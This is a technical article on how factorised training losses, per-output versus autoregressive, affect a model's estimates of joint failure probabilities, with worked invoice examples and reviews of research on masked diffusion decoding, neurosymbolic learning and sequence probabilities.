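# Factorised training losses and the estimation of joint model failures

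## Joint failures and what a factorised loss assumes

A joint failure is two or more failures occurring together. For example, a diagnostic model may miss two findings on one scan, or several language models may give the same wrong answer to one question. The probability of a joint failure matters most where people rely on one safeguard to catch what another misses, because harm gets through only when both fail at once.

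Few machine-learning models learn these probabilities directly. Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss, and developers mostly use a factorised loss, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each output, token or example. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as a unit.) Some factorised losses treat failures as independent, but others do not, including the one used to train most large language models. Even when a loss does treat failures as independent, the model can either underestimate or overestimate how often they coincide. The common view that every factorised loss assumes independence, and so makes a model underestimate joint failures, is therefore only partly right.

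### Marginal and joint probabilities

The marginal probability of an event is its probability taken alone, whatever happens to the others. A joint failure probability is the probability that a named set of failures all occur together. Two events A and B are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

and it is this property that lets anyone compute the joint probability from the marginals alone. Conditional independence is the same equation with some further information Z in hand. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) requires it to hold for every value of Z: once one knows Z, learning about A reveals nothing more about B. Two events can be conditionally independent given Z and still strongly dependent for anyone who does not know Z. Much of the trouble with joint failures comes from that gap.

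Suppose a system extracts ten fields from each invoice a company receives. One invoice in ten has a layout that confuses it. On those invoices each field comes out wrong with probability 0.55; on all the others, with probability 0.05. Given the layout, the errors have nothing more to do with one another. The odd layout is a common cause, meaning a condition, often unobserved, that raises the chance of several failures at once. The probabilities follow by averaging over the two kinds of invoice:

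- One named field wrong: 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10
- Two named fields both wrong: 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325
- All ten wrong: 0.1 × 0.55¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.00025

Multiplying the fields' individual 10% failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 1% for two fields, which is too low by a factor of about three, and one in ten billion for ten fields, which is too low by a factor of about 2.5 million.

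The same mistake overestimates the chance that at least one of the ten fields is wrong. That chance is 1 − (0.1 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰), or about 46%, whereas independence gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An average invoice contains one wrong field in both calculations, but the common cause concentrates the errors in fewer invoices, so more invoices have no errors and more have many. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the chance of failure for a process that needs every part to work, and underestimates it for a set of backups that fails only when all of them do. If one failure made the others less likely, both biases would be reversed.

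A classroom exercise shows how easily people get the sign of a correlation wrong. In *Independence Assumptions*, lecture notes on forecasting, Denain, Steinhardt and Shah asked students for the chance that Steinhardt would eat cereal the next day and the chance that he would eat it at least once in the next week. One answer was 25% for the day and 70% for the week, where independence would give 87% for the week. Another was 55% and 80%, where independence would give more than 99%. The low weekly answers make better sense if all seven days share a common cause, such as whether he likes cereal at all, which is the second explanation in the notes. The first is that eating cereal one day makes it less likely the next, because he may run out or want a change, but that would raise the weekly figure above the independent one.

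### How far the marginals narrow things down

Without any assumption about dependence, the marginals still set limits on the joint probability. Writing pA and pB for the two marginals,

max(0, pA + pB − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(pA, pB).

The upper limit holds because two events cannot coincide more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit holds because the chance of A or B, which equals pA + pB − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1. Some pattern of dependence reaches each limit, so tightening them requires further information. For events with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8, the limits give a fairly narrow range, 0.5 to 0.7. For rare failures, they allow anything from the two never happening together to the rarer one never happening without the other. If two safeguards each fail once in a million uses, they could fail together anywhere from never to once in a million uses. If the failures are independent,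 the joint rate is one in a trillion, almost at the bottom of that range.

| Event, when each field is wrong 10% of the time | With the common cause | Under independence | Limits set by the marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named fields both wrong | 3.25% | 1% | 0% to 10% |
| All ten fields wrong | about 0.025% | one in ten billion | 0% to 10% |
| At least one of ten wrong | about 46% | about 65% | 10% to 100% |

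### What a loss rewards

A model learns correct probabilities only if its loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) assigns a penalty S(P, y) to a forecaster who issues a distribution P when the outcome is y. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign, so the forecaster maximises a reward, but the condition is the same.

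A simple score can fail the test. Suppose a field is wrong 10% of the time, and let y be 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast p and y, the average penalty is 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p. This is smallest at p = 0, so the best strategy is to declare the failure impossible. The Brier score squares the difference, and its average is smallest at p = 0.1, the true probability.

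Log loss, or cross-entropy loss, is the most important strictly proper scoring rule in machine learning. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit for an event that the model put at 50% and about 3.3 bits for one that it put at 10%. Waghmare and Ziegel note that minimising log loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation.

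However, propriety applies only to the forecasts being scored. If a scoring rule takes an error probability for each of the two fields and scores it against that field's outcome, the best report is 10% for both. A forecaster who thinks the two errors never coincide will make the same report and get the same score as one who thinks they always coincide. To reward the right joint probability, the score has to depend on a forecast for the pair.

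### Two sums that look alike

Logarithms turn products into sums, and for this reason two quite different models end up with losses of similar appearance. Let x be the input and y₁ and y₂ two outputs. A per-output loss predicts each output without seeing the other:

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x).

An autoregressive loss predicts each output from the input and all earlier outputs:

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁).

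Both losses are factorised. The claim that factorised losses assume independence is true of the first when the model makes separate predictions and someone reads their product as a joint probability. Even then, the independence is a property of the joint distribution the model represents. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), a paper on text representations, points out that a product-form model imposes no independence on the true tokens. The best separate predictions are still the correct marginals, however dependent the data are, a result that *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) derives for losses that score each token by itself. The mismatch between the model's joint distribution and the true one increases the log loss by an amount called the total correlation.

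The factorised loss assumes only that failures are independent given the input. Suppose a second model, a monitor, learns to predict which fields of each invoice the first system gets wrong. If the odd layout is visible on the page, the monitor will learn to predict 0.55 for every field of an odd invoice and 0.05 for every field of a normal one. Multiplying the predictions for two fields then gives exactly the right joint failure probability for each invoice, and these products average 3.25% over many invoices. If the monitor's input contains no sign of the layout, it will learn to predict 0.10 for every field, and the product will be 1%. The loss and the network can be identical in both cases, but the estimates differ because the common cause is visible in the input only in the first.

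The autoregressive loss needs no such luck, because it rests on the chain rule of probability:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, derives the rule by repeatedly applying the definition of conditional probability, and stresses that it is an exact identity that requires no modelling assumptions. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also notes that the variables need not be independent. A monitor of this type that still cannot see the layout would give the first field a 0.10 probability of error. If the first field is wrong, the monitor should give 0.325 for the second, because one error raises the probability of an odd layout from 0.10 to 0.55. After two errors, it should give about 0.515 for the third. The product of the first two numbers is 0.0325, the correct joint probability,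 and continuing through all ten fields gives the correct 0.00025. The model does not explicitly include the common cause, but the earlier outputs provide evidence of it.

The chain rule can factorise any joint distribution, with the variables in any order, but some papers describe the factorisation as if it required an assumption. *HermesFlow* (2025), on models that handle both text and images, describes it as relying on an "autoregressive assumption" that each token depends solely on the tokens before it. This fairly describes what the network sees at each step, but it would be mistaken as a claim about the data. Designers do make a real assumption when they shorten the context so that the model no longer conditions on some earlier outputs.

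The chain rule also has a limit. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) observes that it concerns only expressive power: some set of conditional probabilities reproduces the true joint distribution, but training may not find that set, and generation may not go well even if it does. Language models are also not all trained with the same loss. Masked diffusion models, which fill in several hidden tokens at once, learn from separate predictions for those tokens. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) describes a test in which such a model returned the marginal distribution of each hidden token but not the joint probability of a pair.

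### Joint over what

The joint failures discussed so far involve several outputs for one input. The term also covers three other situations, and a model or method that handles one of them may be useless for the rest.

A joint prediction covers several inputs together, such as the next ten invoices from a new supplier. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin to show that forecasters who agree on every single toss can disagree about a series of tosses. One forecaster believes that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on each toss, independently of the others. Another believes that it always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give each toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3. The tosses depend on one another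 for the second forecaster only because that forecaster does not know which coin it is. A model's ignorance about a new supplier would link its errors in the same way. An autoregressive loss over the fields of one invoice does not by itself capture this link, because the loss scores each invoice separately.

Several models may also fail on the same case. The probability of this is the joint probability that matters when a developer has one model check another's work. It depends on what the models share, regardless of what any one of them represents internally.

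Finally, Denain and colleagues give two examples of joint events in the world. Before 2008, banks pooled risky mortgages and sold "senior" slices of the pool, which would lose money only after the junior slices had absorbed the first losses. The risk assessments treated defaults as independent, or nearly so, but then a fall in national house prices made many borrowers default at once. In the 2016 US presidential election, a simple simulation that draws each state's polling error separately gives Hillary Clinton more than a 99% chance of winning. Her chance stays above 99% with a fatter-tailed distribution, because this changes each state's marginal distribution but not the dependence between states.

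Engineers have long dealt with joint failures. If ten backup components each fail 1% of the time, and 1% of those failures come from a cause that disables all ten, the whole set fails about once in 10,000 trials. Assuming independence would put the probability at 10⁻²⁰. When a deficiency is found in one component of a nuclear plant, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raise both the failure probability of that component and the probability that its backups share the problem. In the NRC's experience, this increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk.

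### Whose estimate

An assessor can get any of these joint probabilities in three ways: read it from the distribution defined by the probabilities a model computes, ask a language model to state it in words, or calculate it from records of past failures. The three figures can differ, and a fault in one does not prove a fault in another. For instance, training on text scores the tokens of a stated percentage as text, which does not by itself tie the percentage to anything else the model computes.

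The assessor's figure in particular can be wrong for reasons unrelated to training. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts a popular argument against language models: with a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token text is error-free only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. The person doing this calculation assumes that the errors are independent. The autoregressive loss used to train these models makes no such assumption, and *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes the same formula as the result of "naively" treating errors as independent.

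An assessor with the invoice records could avoid the mistake by counting joint errors directly. Among 10,000 invoices, about 325 would have both of two named fields wrong, which gives a rate of 3.25% without any assumption about dependence. Only two or three invoices, if any, would have all ten fields wrong, and people go back to multiplying the fields' error rates mostly when they have so few cases to count.

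## Losses that score each output separately

Many classifiers use a training loss that scores each output separately. A diagnostic model for fourteen findings on a chest scan usually produces fourteen probabilities, and its loss is the sum of fourteen cross-entropy terms. A segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, usually produces one distribution per pixel, and its loss adds up one cross-entropy term for each.

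Although the fourteen findings share most of the network, the model treats them as independent given the scan, because it computes one fixed probability for each finding and multiplies them. Fourteen yes-or-no findings can combine in 16,384 ways, so fourteen numbers cannot describe every possible pattern of dependence. A model can represent dependence by fixing some outputs before it predicts the rest, or by taking in a random input that all the outputs share. The shared input can link the outputs even when the loss scores each location separately.

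Some text generators have the same output layer. Non-autoregressive translation systems predict all the words of a translation at once, which is faster than writing from left to right. According to *DA-DLM* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), these systems tend to mix fragments of different valid translations. Masked diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps. At each step, the model computes a separate distribution for every masked position, and the decoder (the procedure that turns predictions into text) fills in one or more of those positions.

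In masked diffusion models, whether the output tokens are independent depends on the decoder as well as the training loss. If the decoder fills in one token per step, each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, and the chain rule applies. When it fills in eight at once, those eight are independent of each other given the text so far. The same trained network therefore represents different joint distributions depending on how many tokens the decoder fills in per step.

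### What the product leaves out

The cost of independence has an exact measure. Let q be the true joint distribution of the outputs y₁, …, yₙ given the input, let qᵢ be its marginals, and let pᵢ be the model's separate predictions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra log loss, on average, from forecasting with the model's distribution instead of the true one:

KL(q ‖ p₁ × … × pₙ) = average of log [ q(y) / (p₁(y₁) × … × pₙ(yₙ)) ],

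where y follows q. Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by the product of the true marginals splits this into two parts:

Suppose q is the true joint distribution of n outputs, with marginals q₁, …, qₙ, and a model predicts each output separately with distributions p₁, …, pₙ. The KL divergence of q from the product of the model's distributions is then:

KL(q ‖ p₁ × … × pₙ) = average of log [ q(y) / (q₁(y₁) × … × qₙ(yₙ)) ] + KL(q₁ ‖ p₁) + … + KL(qₙ ‖ pₙ),

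where the average is over y drawn from q. The first term measures the dependence between the outputs. It doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so training can reduce only the remaining terms, which compare each predicted distribution with the true marginal.

The average on the right is the total correlation. It equals the sum of the marginal entropies minus the joint entropy, where entropy is the average log loss of a perfect forecast. It is zero only when the outputs are independent given the input. The remaining terms measure how far each separate prediction is from the correct marginal.

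The model's predictions appear only in those remaining terms. More examples, longer training or a larger network can reduce these terms to zero, but cannot change the total correlation, which is a property of the data. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahin, Cevher and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split and calls the total correlation the "joint dependence error". Huang and colleagues showed in 2022 that it is a lower bound for non-autoregressive translation, and Ji and colleagues apply the bound to each step of a diffusion language model.

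The problem also won't show up in the training curve. The lowest possible per-output loss is the sum of the marginal entropies, and a model that reaches it can't learn anything more from that loss.

A more informative input can reduce the total correlation even when more examples cannot, because the total correlation is conditional on the input. In the invoice monitor's case, it falls to zero once the monitor is shown the odd layout. Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit in translation systems that revise their output over several passes, since each pass has more context. But extra information can also create dependence. If an invoice's printed total reveals that exactly one of two fields is wrong, but not which one, then an error in one field rules out an error in the other, even if the two were independent before.

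For two invoice fields and a monitor that cannot see the layout, the calculation is short:

| Outcome for two named fields | True probability | Product of marginals | Contribution to total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 3.25% | 1% | 0.055 bits |
| Exactly one wrong | 13.5% | 18% | −0.056 bits |
| Neither wrong | 83.25% | 81% | 0.033 bits |

Each contribution is the true probability times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the product of the marginals. The contributions add up to about 0.03 bits, or about 3% of the total log loss of about 0.94 bits for a monitor with perfect marginals. A developer could easily dismiss such a small difference, even though the monitor underestimates the probability of joint failure by a factor of more than three.

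With all ten fields, the total correlation rises to about 0.69 bits. The product most underestimates the probability that all ten fields are wrong, but this outcome is so rare that it contributes only about 0.005 bits. Total correlation weights every outcome by how often it occurs, so a small value is weak evidence that the product accurately estimates the probability of a rare joint failure.

### Filling in several tokens at once

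The error is much easier to see when common outcomes are strongly linked. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two masked positions that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability one half. The correct marginals are 50% each for "New" and "Los" in the first position, and 50% each for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. A decoder that samples both positions in the same step produces each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so half of its output is "New Angeles" or "Los York". Each marginal has an entropy of one bit, as does the correct joint distribution, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. A decoder that fills in "New" first and then runs the model again avoids the error but needs a second step.

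Errors of this kind can spread. *LatLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write several lines of a calculation in parallel. In one example, the third line has to copy the result of the second. Under a fixed schedule, the model fills in that token three rounds before the result exists. It writes 5 instead of 7, and every later token is consistent with the wrong value. When the decoder can delay low-confidence tokens, the same network gets the right answer but takes 20 rounds instead of 14. Writing one token at a time takes 41 rounds.

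On a larger set of such problems, the model with the waiting rule was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for an earlier design with a fixed schedule. Zhang and colleagues matched the two models in size and training data, but they were different models, so the difference in scheduling may not explain the whole gap.

A decoder can also try to avoid filling in linked tokens together. Sahin and colleagues revealed one masked token at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for other positions changed. The predictions changed more at positions where the model gave the revealed token more attention, which is the weight a network gives to one position when it computes its output at another. A decoder that postpones tokens linked in this way to uncertain ones improved accuracy on mathematics and coding tests by roughly ten percentage points on average, for the same number of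 model runs, in the fastest settings, where it fills in many tokens per step. Both methods change only which tokens are filled in together and leave the output layer as it is, whereas Ji and colleagues build links between tokens into the model itself.

### How much the marginals reveal about dependence

Most decoders use the marginals to choose which tokens to fill in together, for example by taking the positions where the model is most confident. The marginals cannot determine the total correlation. Asadov and colleagues compare four independent fair coins with four coins that always show exactly two heads. Every coin is fair in both cases, but the total correlation is zero in the first and about 1.4 bits in the second. The marginals only set an upper limit on the total correlation, equal to the sum of their entropies minus the largest entropy.

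Trained models might still follow regular patterns that make the dependence predictable. To test this, the same study used Wikipedia articles and Python problems to estimate the total correlation for blocks of four adjacent tokens in two families of masked diffusion model, Dream-Coder 7B and LLaDA 8B. Each family has a base version and an "instruct" version, which was trained further to follow instructions.

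One run of the model gives the marginal entropies. The researchers estimated the joint entropy with the chain rule. They went through the four positions in a random order, and at each one they recorded the entropy of the model's prediction, sampled a token from that prediction and wrote the token into the text before moving on. The sum of the four entropies is one estimate of the joint entropy, and they averaged 64 estimates per block. On artificial tasks with a known answer, the method was accurate to within 0.009 bits.

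The measurement also depends on reading the right part of the model's output. LLaDA gives its prediction for a token at that token's own position, while Dream gives it one position earlier. Asadov and colleagues therefore ran three checks on each model:

- They hid known tokens and tested which position gave them the highest probability.
- They confirmed that identical inputs produced identical outputs.
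- They had the model write text, which collapses into repetition when the position is wrong.

These precautions mattered because reading Dream at the wrong position gave a median total correlation below −4 bits in blocks with text visible on both sides, and total correlation can never be negative.

| Model | Mean total correlation, text visible on both sides | Mean total correlation, rest of text masked | Typical error when predicting it from marginals (same two settings) |
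|---|---|---|---|
| Dream base | 1.70 bits | 4.90 bits | 1.13 and 1.09 bits |
| Dream instruct | 0.54 bits | 2.54 bits | 1.62 and 1.84 bits |
| LLaDA base | 1.78 bits | 5.47 bits | 0.74 and 1.05 bits |
| LLaDA instruct | 1.67 bits | 5.03 bits | 0.87 and 1.17 bits |

Outside Dream-instruct, the best of 40 prediction methods was typically off by 0.74 to 1.17 bits. Simply guessing half the upper limit gave errors 1.8 to 3.7 times as large. Most of the accuracy still came from the limit, because the total correlation of real blocks was usually about half of it. An error of one bit is large, since the total correlation in the "New York" example is only one bit. With blocks of eight tokens, the best method's typical error rose to between 1.6 and 2.6 bits.

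Dream-instruct was the exception, mainly on prose, where the error exceeded 2 bits. Its predictions depend heavily on the order in which tokens are revealed, so no single joint distribution fits all of them, and the estimate can't be interpreted as a total correlation. When Asadov and colleagues directly measured the cost of filling in four tokens at once on Dream-instruct prose, it exceeded their estimate by a median of 4.4 bits in one setting and 5.6 bits in the other. On the base models, the gap was 0.4 to 1.1 bits for prose and for blocks with the rest of the text masked. The estimate still ranked those blocks in nearly the right order, but the figures in the table probably understate the true cost.

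### Does independence make models overconfident?

In all these cases, a model trained with a per-output loss at least learns the right marginals. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, disagree about a setting where assuming independence may distort the marginals too. In these systems, a network estimates the probabilities of basic facts, or concepts, and often the only training signal is a rule that the concepts must satisfy.

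Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a traffic light whose red and green lamps cannot both be on. Their training loss, known as the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. If the model predicts the two lamps independently, that probability is

1 − P(red) × P(green).

It reaches 1 only when one of the two predictions is exactly zero. Suppose an image shows that one lamp is lit but not which one. The correct belief is 50% for "only red" and 50% for "only green", which has the same structure as the "New York" example. The correct marginals are therefore one half each, but an independent model with these marginals gives the forbidden combination a probability of 25% and has a loss of about 0.42 bits. Training can remove that loss only by making the model certain that a particular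 lamp is off, although nothing in the image supports this.

The paper proves more generally that an independent distribution minimises the semantic loss if and only if it is certain of the values of some concepts and those values alone guarantee that the rule holds. The proof covers a single input and a rule that must always hold. A model with a separate probability for each combination of lamps does not have this limitation, because it can set "both on" to zero and divide the probability among the other combinations in any proportion.

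The semantic loss is a joint objective because it depends on several outputs together. The restriction comes from the output layer, so changing only the loss will not remove it.

Faronius, Zuidberg dos Martires and De Raedt challenged this account with experiments in a 2025 conference poster, *Independence is not the issue*. They attribute the problem to determinism, meaning a rule that the model must satisfy with certainty. They represented the lamps with images of handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off. An independent model became overconfident, but so did one whose prediction for green depended on red. When the rule was false in 60% of cases, an independent model did not show this bias. The poster concludes that independence has nothing to do with the problem.

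The experiments do not support a claim this strong. They show that a model can be overconfident even when its predictions depend on each other, but such a model could still have represented the correct belief. The proof shows that an independent model trained on a rule that always holds cannot represent the correct belief when either lamp might be the one that is lit. The proof does not cover the test in which the rule was often false.

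Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) raise a different objection in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They argue that the 2024 proof uses a truncated semantic loss, which counts only examples that satisfy the rule. The original loss also counts examples that break it. When trained on both kinds of example, two independent networks, one per lamp, showed no bias. But a single network that chose among all four combinations came to favour one permitted combination for images that satisfied the rule, whatever the image showed. Earlier work had proved a similar effect for a one-layer network, in which whichever permitted answer starts out ahead keeps increasing its lead.

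In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) answer that the traffic light is too easy once training includes violations. Two lit lamps are the only way to break the rule, so the network can learn from each violation what a lit lamp looks like. The researchers tested a task without this help, in which the label records only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right. All 20 independent models learned to predict the labels, but 11 learned the swapped digits. The models were highly confident in whichever reading they had learned.

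When the two digits differ, a model that represented the ambiguity would give 50% each to (0, 1) and (1, 0). An independent model cannot do this, because with marginals of one half it would also put half its probability on equal digits and fail to predict the label. The paper proves that independent models can express every degree of uncertainty between the competing readings only if each true combination of concepts has at most two candidates, and these differ in a single concept.

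Removing independence did not by itself improve calibration on this task, where an autoregressive model trained with the semantic loss had the same average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) as the independent model, about 55%. The error fell to about 10% with a loss that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all combinations consistent with the label. But on the traffic light task, that loss raised the autoregressive model's calibration error from 0.1% to 15%, because the training examples there identify the right combination, so an even spread is wrong.

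The two sides largely address different questions. Van Krieken and colleagues prove what an independent model cannot represent, while the critics show that training can make a more flexible model overconfident too. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes independence as a modelling choice and limits the results about it to systems that impose it. Some neurosymbolic programming languages can express dependence through extra variables that act as common causes, but van Krieken and colleagues note that standard benchmarks come with fixed programs without such variables.

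### When independence makes a model too vague

When the outputs are dependent, a model that has the correct marginals but treats the outputs as independent is underconfident overall. The product of the marginals has the highest entropy of any joint distribution with those marginals, and its entropy exceeds that of the true distribution by exactly the total correlation. It spreads probability over combinations that rarely or never occur. In the "New York" example, covering 90% of the probability takes only two pairs under the true distribution, but all four under the product.

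In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) observed this effect in a system for robots. The system uses GPT-4.1, which can answer questions about images, to estimate the probability that individual facts hold in a scene, such as whether a shelf is clear. It multiplies these probabilities, discards physically impossible combinations and collects the most likely remaining states until their total probability reaches a target. A planner can then look for actions that work in every collected state.

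Azran and Keren simulated a shared error, such as bad lighting, that corrupts several answers at once. They gave the system the exact resulting marginals, so its only remaining mistake was assuming independence. With a target of 90%, its list was up to 4.6 times as long as the shortest list that would meet the target under the correct joint distribution. The list contained the true state of the scene in 84% to 98% of cases, while the single most likely state was correct in as few as 3.8%.

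The longer lists did not fully protect the system. The list's total probability under the simulated joint distribution is a more direct test of this than coverage of the true scene, because the simulated error changes the probabilities but not the scene. On average, this total was never more than 4.4 percentage points below the one the system reported, but many individual lists missed the 90% target. In the worst setting, only 27% of lists reached it.

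A list that reaches 90% coverage can still omit joint failures with a combined probability of up to 10%, so this coverage is little evidence that the product estimates rare joint failures well.

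## Autoregressive losses and the probability of a whole sequence

A model that predicts each output separately has extra loss because it ignores the dependence between outputs, and more training cannot remove it. An autoregressive loss avoids this problem because its terms add up to the log loss of the whole sequence. In practice, a trained language model can still be far from the true joint distribution, and even a correct sequence probability does not by itself give the probability of a failure.

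### Why the token losses add up

For a model p and a whole output sequence y, taking the negative logarithm of both sides of the chain rule gives

−log p(y | x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The left side is the log loss of the whole sequence and the right side is the autoregressive loss, so the two losses are equal for every model and every sequence. Log loss is strictly proper, so its average is lowest only when p is the true joint distribution q.

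The excess over that minimum is the KL divergence of q from p, and it splits into one term per position:

KL(q ‖ p) = average of [KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ].

Here KLₜ compares the true and predicted distributions of output t after the same prefix (the outputs before it), with prefixes drawn from q. No term can be negative, so the loss reaches its minimum only when the model predicts the true distribution after every prefix that occurs in the data.

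The invoice monitor that cannot see the layout minimises its loss by assigning a probability of 0.10 to an error in the first field. For the second field, it should assign 0.325 after an error and 0.075 after a correct field. A monitor that always assigned 0.10 would have the right marginals, but its loss would be higher by the total correlation of the two fields, about 0.03 bits. An autoregressive monitor can learn to avoid this extra loss.

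However, the loss gives little weight to rare prefixes. The first nine fields are all wrong on about one invoice in 2,200, and the tenth is then wrong with probability 0.55. If the monitor has learned everything else but still estimates this probability as 0.10, it will underestimate the probability that all ten fields are wrong by a factor of 5.5. Its average loss will rise by only 0.0004 bits, out of about 4 bits per invoice, which is too small a change to notice in a training curve.

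### Small errors over a long sequence

Errors in the conditional probabilities also accumulate. Suppose a model's log loss exceeds the minimum by 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) per token. Over 500 tokens the excess is 5 nats, so the model's probability for a whole sequence of real text is typically too low by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, although the typical factor per token is only 1.01. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes the same effect, in which gaps that add up in log space distort the sequence probability exponentially.

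The factor of 150 applies to the probability of the exact wording. If the model is slightly wrong about which of two synonyms a writer will choose, its probability that the text contains a factual error may still be right. But an excess of 5 nats is also compatible with a very large mistake about a rare failure. Assigning a probability of one in a million to a failure whose true probability is one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 nats to the expected loss, a sixtieth of that excess. Average loss is therefore weak evidence about rare failures for an autoregressive model, just as total correlation was for separate predictions.

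### The same events in a different order

By the chain rule, the probability that two fields are both wrong is the same whichever field is considered first. Left-to-right training covers only one of the two calculations. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the name for the problem that arises when a model's conditional probabilities multiply to different joint probabilities in different orders. With two tokens, training improves p(x₁) and p(x₂ | x₁) but does not directly train the network's prediction of x₁ when it reads x₂ first. The learned joint distribution does determine p(x₁ | x₂) through Bayes' rule, but calculating it requires scoring every possible x₁, which the network doesn't do when it reads a reversed prompt.

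Kitouni and colleagues tested this with made-up pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. After training on all the pairs and some of the queries, an autoregressive model correctly answered 100% of new queries that gave a key and asked for its value, but 0% of those that gave a value and asked for its key. Adding copies of the training text with the tokens reversed did not help, because this also reversed the tokens inside each key. A model trained to fill in masked tokens, with the masked share varying at random between none and all, got 100% in both directions.

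The gap was smaller on real text. Mistral 7B, a language model trained further on Wikipedia passages, answered 21% of questions that followed the order of the passage and 5.2% of reversed ones. Among much smaller models trained from scratch, the random-masking model did better than the autoregressive one on reversed questions (7.9% against 4.3%) but worse on those in passage order (11% against 14%). Kitouni and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the harder task of predicting from every possible context.

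These experiments test recall, not estimates of risk, but the same weakness could affect an assessor who reads joint probabilities from a language model. If incident reports nearly always mention a power cut before the data loss it caused, a model may have learned how often data loss follows a power cut but be unable to estimate how often a power cut preceded data loss. Calculating the joint probability in both orders is an easy check, because if the results differ, at least one is wrong.

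Models trained in different orders can disagree as well. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, should not depend on the order in which the tokens are predicted. Each conditional probability is a ratio of two joint probabilities, so multiplying them cancels everything except the probability of the full sequence. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, some forwards, some backwards and some with the tokens in a scrambled order.

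Forward and backward models had nearly the same perplexities on the same texts, with a correlation above 0.99. The forward models were slightly but consistently better, and the gap grew with model size. Models trained on scrambled text were much worse, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a bias in the attention mechanism towards certain positions, such as nearby tokens. By the chain rule, each model still defines a valid joint distribution, but some orders are harder to learn than others.

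### Correct prefixes and generated ones

During training, the model predicts each token after a prefix of real text. When it generates text, the prefix is its own output, which may contain mistakes that never occur in the training data. The formula above averages its terms over prefixes from q, so a low loss does not guarantee accurate predictions after prefixes that only the model produces. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting drift by its usual name, exposure bias. It affects probability estimates made by sampling from the model. Scoring a given string avoids generated prefixes, though the string may still be unlike the training data.

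Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this drift in four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's entropy on its own text with its log loss on human text, which would be equal at every position if the model had learned the true distribution. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories or solutions to coding problems for up to 1,024 tokens, and the researchers averaged the results over 5,000 samples.

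The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising. Larger models barely narrowed this gap on articles and stories. At the rate Cao and colleagues' theory predicts for stories, reducing the gap by a factor of ten would take about ten billion times as much data. The newer models improved slightly faster than that, but would still need tens of millions of times as much. The gap shrank faster on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally writes a token it saw only once in training and then loses coherence, and that human language has many such rare tokens.

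If an assessor samples long continuations from one of these base models to see how often several things go wrong, the later parts of the samples will be more disordered than real text. Instruction tuning had the opposite effect in the same study. It lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

### What reinforcement learning changes

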